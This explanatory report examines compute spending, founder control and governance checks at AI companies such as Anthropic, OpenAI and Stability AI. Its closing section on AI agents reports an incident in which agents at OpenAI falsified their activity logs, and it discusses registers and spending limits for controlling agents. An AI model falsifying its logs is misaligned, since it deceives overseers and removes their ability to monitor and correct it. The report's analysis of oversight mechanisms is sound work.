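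How long Anthropic's cash would last without growth depends on its costs other than compute. The company earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its revenue of $11.56 billion that quarter implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion, which growth of 77% would raise to $9.8 billion in the third quarter. Total operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, so the other costs were about $7.7 billion, or $31 billion a year.

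If revenue and other costs stayed at those levels, Anthropic would use about $34 billion in the first year and $80 billion a year after that, so its $237 billion would last until about spring 2030. This estimate is rough because Anthropic pays some staff costs in shares and may buy compute beyond its commitments. Still, it is in a far better position than Stability AI, which had less than $4 million when it stopped paying its cloud bills.

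Falling revenue would be more dangerous. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time while the company still owes its suppliers. WeWork had the same problem, because its leases were long and its memberships were short. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one or two could matter.

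Amodei addressed this risk in December 2025, saying that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring, and that buying too little would send customers to competitors. The company therefore plans for weak growth, near the 10th percentile of its scenarios. If those scenarios are accurate, growth would fall short of the plan only about one time in ten. That is a sensible margin for one year's contracts, but outsiders cannot check the scenarios, and the commitments have become much larger since he spoke.

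### Who decides on compute

Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, is one of the seven founders. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, joined in 2024 and has no vote in Founder LLC. If Rao objected to the size of a contract, he would be opposing a colleague who helps control the shareholder vote. He could take his concerns to the audit committee, whose members are all independent directors.

It is unclear which compute contracts need the board's approval, or how much Brown can commit on his own. Delaware law lets the board require its approval for any contract it considers important. The trust's four directors could then reject a contract the founders want, which makes them the strongest potential check on Anthropic's spending. It is uncertain whether they would use that power on a commercial question, because the trust's purpose is much broader than overseeing spending.

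Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for training, research and customers, and does not disclose how it divides that pool. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic needed more revenue, it could sell some of this capacity to customers, provided there was demand, but its compute bill would stay the same.

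For now, customers want more than Anthropic can supply, so each chip used for research could probably have earned money serving them. Several founders have a direct interest in how the company divides its chips. Kaplan is chief science officer, McCandlish is chief architect, and Olah leads research into how models work internally, which is part of Anthropic's safety work. Olah's vote in Founder LLC gives that work a more powerful advocate than OpenAI's Superalignment team had after Sutskever lost his board seat, though it does not guarantee his team any chips.

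## Proposed and enacted checks on founders and their spending

Few AI companies have a body like Anthropic's trust, whose directors could reject a contract the founders want. Researchers, lawmakers, lenders and suppliers offer other checks. How well each check works against a controlling founder depends on what information it covers, who receives the findings, and whether the founder can remove it.

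| Check | What it can see | Who receives the findings | Can a controlling founder remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Contracts, usage records, staff interviews | The board | Yes, by replacing directors |
| Board risk committee | What managers and auditors report | The full board | Yes, by replacing directors |
| Public decision record | Who approved a decision and whether anyone objected | The public, in summary | Yes, while it is voluntary |
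| Shareholder lawsuit | Mainly formal board papers at first | A court | No, but the company can make suits harder |
| State safety audit | Safety practices | Depends on the state's law | No, though Congress could override the law |
| Loan conditions | Accounts and cash | The lender | Only by repaying or renegotiating |
| Supplier's credit limit | Usage and unpaid bills | The supplier | Only by paying or changing supplier |

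### An auditor who reports to the board

An internal audit unit tests a company's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that outside directors on most boards work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they know less than the people they oversee. A chief risk officer can give them an estimate of how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell them whether to trust it.

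Schuett is mainly concerned with safety. The auditors he proposes would check whether a lab had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities, whether researchers were playing down bad results, and whether the lab was keeping its published promises. They would also take complaints from employees who feared retaliation.

The same unit could check computing use by, for example, picking 50 large jobs from the cluster's records, finding out who approved each one, and comparing its cost with the quota. At Stability AI, such a check could have established who approved the outside project that used $2.5 million of computing time. Auditors could also compare cloud contracts with officers' signing limits and report any breach directly to the directors.

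Schuett admits that audits annoy senior staff and may delay a release by weeks or months. But he argues that haste is expensive too, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. He wants outside auditors as well because managers can gain informal influence over internal ones. Few people know both auditing and AI. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors.

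Founder control is a bigger obstacle. If Murati has the board votes reported at Thinking Machines, she could outvote all the other directors even if auditors convinced them. Auditors would be more useful at OpenAI, where the chief executive cannot outvote the board, or at a company whose founder does not know about the waste.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where SpaceX and Anthropic listed, has no such rule.

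### What twelve companies promise about board oversight

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, examined whether AI companies promise to have a board risk committee, a small group of directors who follow the company's most serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a percentage score and a reason for each criterion.

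Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

The researchers found board-level risk committee oversight at only three companies: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Anthropic. Anthropic scored low because its board had no designated risk committee, though it received risk reports and approved policy changes. The table also shows that Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, did comparatively well on internal audit.

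| Company | Board risk oversight | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% |

None of the 12 scored above 25% on both. A committee without auditors knows mainly what managers choose to tell it. If there is no committee, there may be no independent directors with the time to act on what auditors find.

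These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. Microsoft's board may oversee AI risk closely even if the company's safety policy doesn't say so, and a company with a good policy may ignore it. Stelling and colleagues also had to judge how much credit to give vague wording.

Companies can weaken these promises on their own. In 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards and wrote that it "may" give such teams more information. Anthropic later removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it published its reasons.

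A committee is also only as independent as the people who choose its members. OpenAI's safety committee has some protection because it belongs to the foundation, but a founder who elects most of a board can usually change that board's committees too. Whitehead notes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that most banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper.

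### Putting a name to each decision

Outsiders often cannot tell who made a decision at an AI company. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company record every consequential decision, such as releasing a model. Before acting, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary naming the person who decided. An independent supervisor would keep the evidence and the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object more safely.

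The company would also have to publish who can stop a decision, when that power took effect, and figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. If nobody had ever used or tested that power, the company would have to say so.

Keeping these records costs money and exposes managers to criticism, and the fixed costs would burden smaller labs more. Rosenbacke and colleagues designed the first stage to limit the disadvantage of adopting it before competitors do. A company discloses how it is governed but not its technical secrets, and it does not have to slow down. It does give up the chance to claim later that nobody knew about a problem.

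The later stages of the proposed checks would cost more. In these stages, an independent team, paid from a fund shared by the labs, could halt any training run that exceeded an agreed amount of compute. The team's power to do this would require a contract and eventually a law. A lab that accepted such a limit alone might fall behind its competitors, so the limits would take effect only after enough labs had signed the contract.

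A decision record would also suit large compute contracts. In April 2026 outsiders had to rely on unnamed sources to learn whether OpenAI's finance chief had doubts about its contracts. A record made before signing could have shown whether she objected and how Altman answered. But a founder with enough votes could record the objection and sign anyway.

The full scheme is untested at an AI lab. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with 50 older examples, from juries to flight recorders, and acknowledge that several of these mechanisms have failed. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

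### Holding a company to its mission

A public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its purpose is difficult to enforce. Lévesque (2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, despite their different structures. Three companies are a small sample, and a decision that makes money may also serve the mission.

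AI companies have weakened their shareholders to protect their missions, but *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, raises the possibility that pressure from others around the company is a greater threat. This fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when staff and Microsoft did more than shareholder votes to bring Altman back.

In *Coming Soon*, her summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) identifies levers that include shareholder activism and the disclosure duties of listed companies. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "benefit humanity" as too vague to mislead anyone. A specific claim, for example that an outside team tests every model before release, is easier to disprove.

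Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations provide little evidence for a lawsuit. The companies have to report on their public benefit only to shareholders and only every two years, using measures they can choose themselves, according to B Lab's *The rise of benefit corporations*. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls shareholder suits a hollow remedy.

Listing a public benefit corporation makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty. In Delaware, shareholders need 2% of the shares to sue if the company is private. If it is listed, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. An investor could therefore sue Anthropic with about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at the offer price, while shareholders of OpenAI, which is private, would need a stake worth $25 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

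Winning in court would still be hard, because the law protects an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it. The law professor Michael Dorff calls benefit-corporation laws "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools" (quoted in Joo, 2026, *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*), meaning that they help companies that already want to behave well. Joo agrees but is less optimistic about what that means for the laws.

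### Suing directors who failed to look

Delaware's test for failed oversight comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company accused of making illegal payments to doctors. A shareholder must show more than carelessness, namely that directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks or had one and knowingly ignored it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what can meet this test. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Managers had received warnings, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and its minutes showed no discussion of the problem. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because food safety was essential to the company's business. An AI lab's directors might face a similar claim if they had no regular way of hearing about dangerous models.

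A claim about compute spending would be much weaker. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed oversight claims over Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, because directors are not liable merely for misjudging a business risk. A ruinous cloud contract would usually count as a business risk too. The claim would be stronger if directors had ignored signs of false accounts.

Few oversight claims succeed, partly because shareholders must give specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can demand most of the company's evidence. They usually must also explain why the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. Any damages go to the company, so a small investor has little reason to pay for the case. A board can often defeat an oversight claim by showing that it received regular reports, even if it handled them badly.

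Delaware made it harder to sue controlling shareholders in 2025. Suppose a founder controls a lab and also owns a chip company that sells the lab $2 billion of equipment. The deal is now largely safe from challenge if either a committee of disinterested directors approves it in good faith, knowing the important facts, or the other shareholders approve it in a fair vote. Previously the founder usually needed both approvals to keep a court from examining the price. The founder still needs both to buy out the public shareholders.

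The 2025 law also limited shareholders' access mainly to formal company records, such as minutes and board papers. The Blue Bell case might have survived this change, because the minutes showed the gap in board oversight. A founder's private messages with a supplier would be harder to obtain.

Texas allows further barriers to suing directors, such as SpaceX's 3% ownership threshold. Whitehead says states compete for large listings by offering directors more protection.

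### Safety audits leave the budget alone

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits from 2028. Because this is a legal requirement rather than a voluntary promise, a founder cannot abolish it by changing the board.

Congress could override the Illinois law. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who criticises AI companies' safety practices, describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic circulated. He writes that the bill would undo most of the Illinois law by stopping states from requiring independent evaluations, published safety plans or incident reports. Under the draft, which may change, the federal government could still halt training, but only by proving an imminent risk to a court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days.

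Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These measures would fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A founder who controls a company could choose sympathetic committee members or withdraw the company from the accord.

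Financial penalties may also be too small to matter. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety policy. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $9.8 billion, or $4.4 million an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation would cover about 14 minutes of computing.

None of these safety measures is designed to control spending. A lab could pass every safety audit and still sign a $10 billion contract it cannot afford. Financial audits do not control spending either, because they test whether the accounts are accurate, not whether the founder bought too many chips. Both kinds of audit could use the same records of computing use, which can show a safety auditor that a large training run took place and a finance chief what it cost.

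### Lenders, suppliers and investors

A cloud supplier can limit a founder's spending by capping unpaid bills. Stability AI owed AWS $1 million for July 2023 and $7 million for August. If AWS had stopped service once the debt reached $10 million, and September's use had matched August's, the company would have hit the limit around 9 September. It would have had to pay, find another supplier or cut its research. The cap could also have put the company out of business before it found new investors.

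Prepayment gives a supplier even more protection, because the lab must pay before it uses the machines. This prevents the founder from running up unpaid bills, but the founder can still waste everything the company has paid. A supplier can see whether the chips are in use and whether the customer pays, but rarely has a reason to ask whether an experiment is worthwhile.

Lenders can set conditions on a company's finances. Suppose a lab has $60 million in cash, spends $8 million a month, and has agreed with a lender to keep enough cash for at least six months. Its cash would last seven and a half months. A new cluster costing $3 million a month would reduce that to about five and a half and break the agreement. The lender could then demand repayment or insist on cuts, regardless of the founder's voting power.

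Loan conditions work only if the lender gets accurate figures in time. Lenders also protect their own money first, as Viola Credit did when it emptied most of Builder.ai's accounts. A founder whom investors admire may be able to refinance with a less demanding lender.

Before investing, investors can ask how much compute the company has committed to buy, how soon it can cancel, who can sign contracts, and how many chip-hours go unused. They can then make their investment conditional on a veto over large contracts, which they may be unable to demand once they have invested.

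Activist investors in listed companies have become more interested in AI spending. Legal 500's *When AI Becomes The Activist's Thesis* (2026) reports that some campaigns have moved from governance towards costs, capital spending and valuation. It cites a Barclays count of 136 campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which 52% targeted industrial and technology companies. Activists could not outvote the founder at a company like SpaceX, though they could embarrass him.

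Public investors can also refuse to buy shares, as they did with WeWork. Whitehead warned before SpaceX's listing that a new Nasdaq rule could weaken this check. The rule lets very large companies join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months, and funds that track the index must then buy the shares regardless of how much control the founder has.

A supplier that owns shares in its customer, as Nvidia does at Thinking Machines, is a weaker check. Suppose a chipmaker owns 5% of a lab and sells it $1 billion of chips at a profit of $500 million. If the chips prove useless and the lab's value falls by $1 billion, the chipmaker loses $50 million on its shares but is still $450 million ahead.

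### When the user is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each used $1 of computing an hour, they would cost $720,000 a day. Usage records that cover only employees would not show what was using much of the cluster.

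Agents can also let a researcher exceed a quota meant for people. If a researcher with a quota of 1,000 chip-hours a week starts 20 agents, each with its own allowance of 200, the agents can use another 4,000 chip-hours. To prevent this, the company has to count use by those agents, and by any agents they start, against the researcher's quota.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. The agent would stop on that date unless someone renewed it. This resembles giving an outside researcher's account an end date, but agents are easier to create and forget. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations found agents that nobody had approved, and only about one in five had a procedure for retiring them. A company selling control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough.

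The register also needs records that agents cannot alter. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents falsified their activity logs, so a separate system has to record each agent's actions and compute use.

A monthly budget report would come too late to stop an AI agent from overspending quickly. If an agent mistakenly started 100 jobs at $50 an hour each at 9 p.m. on Friday, it would spend $300,000 by 9 a.m. on Monday. An automatic spending limit of $10,000 would stop the jobs after two hours.
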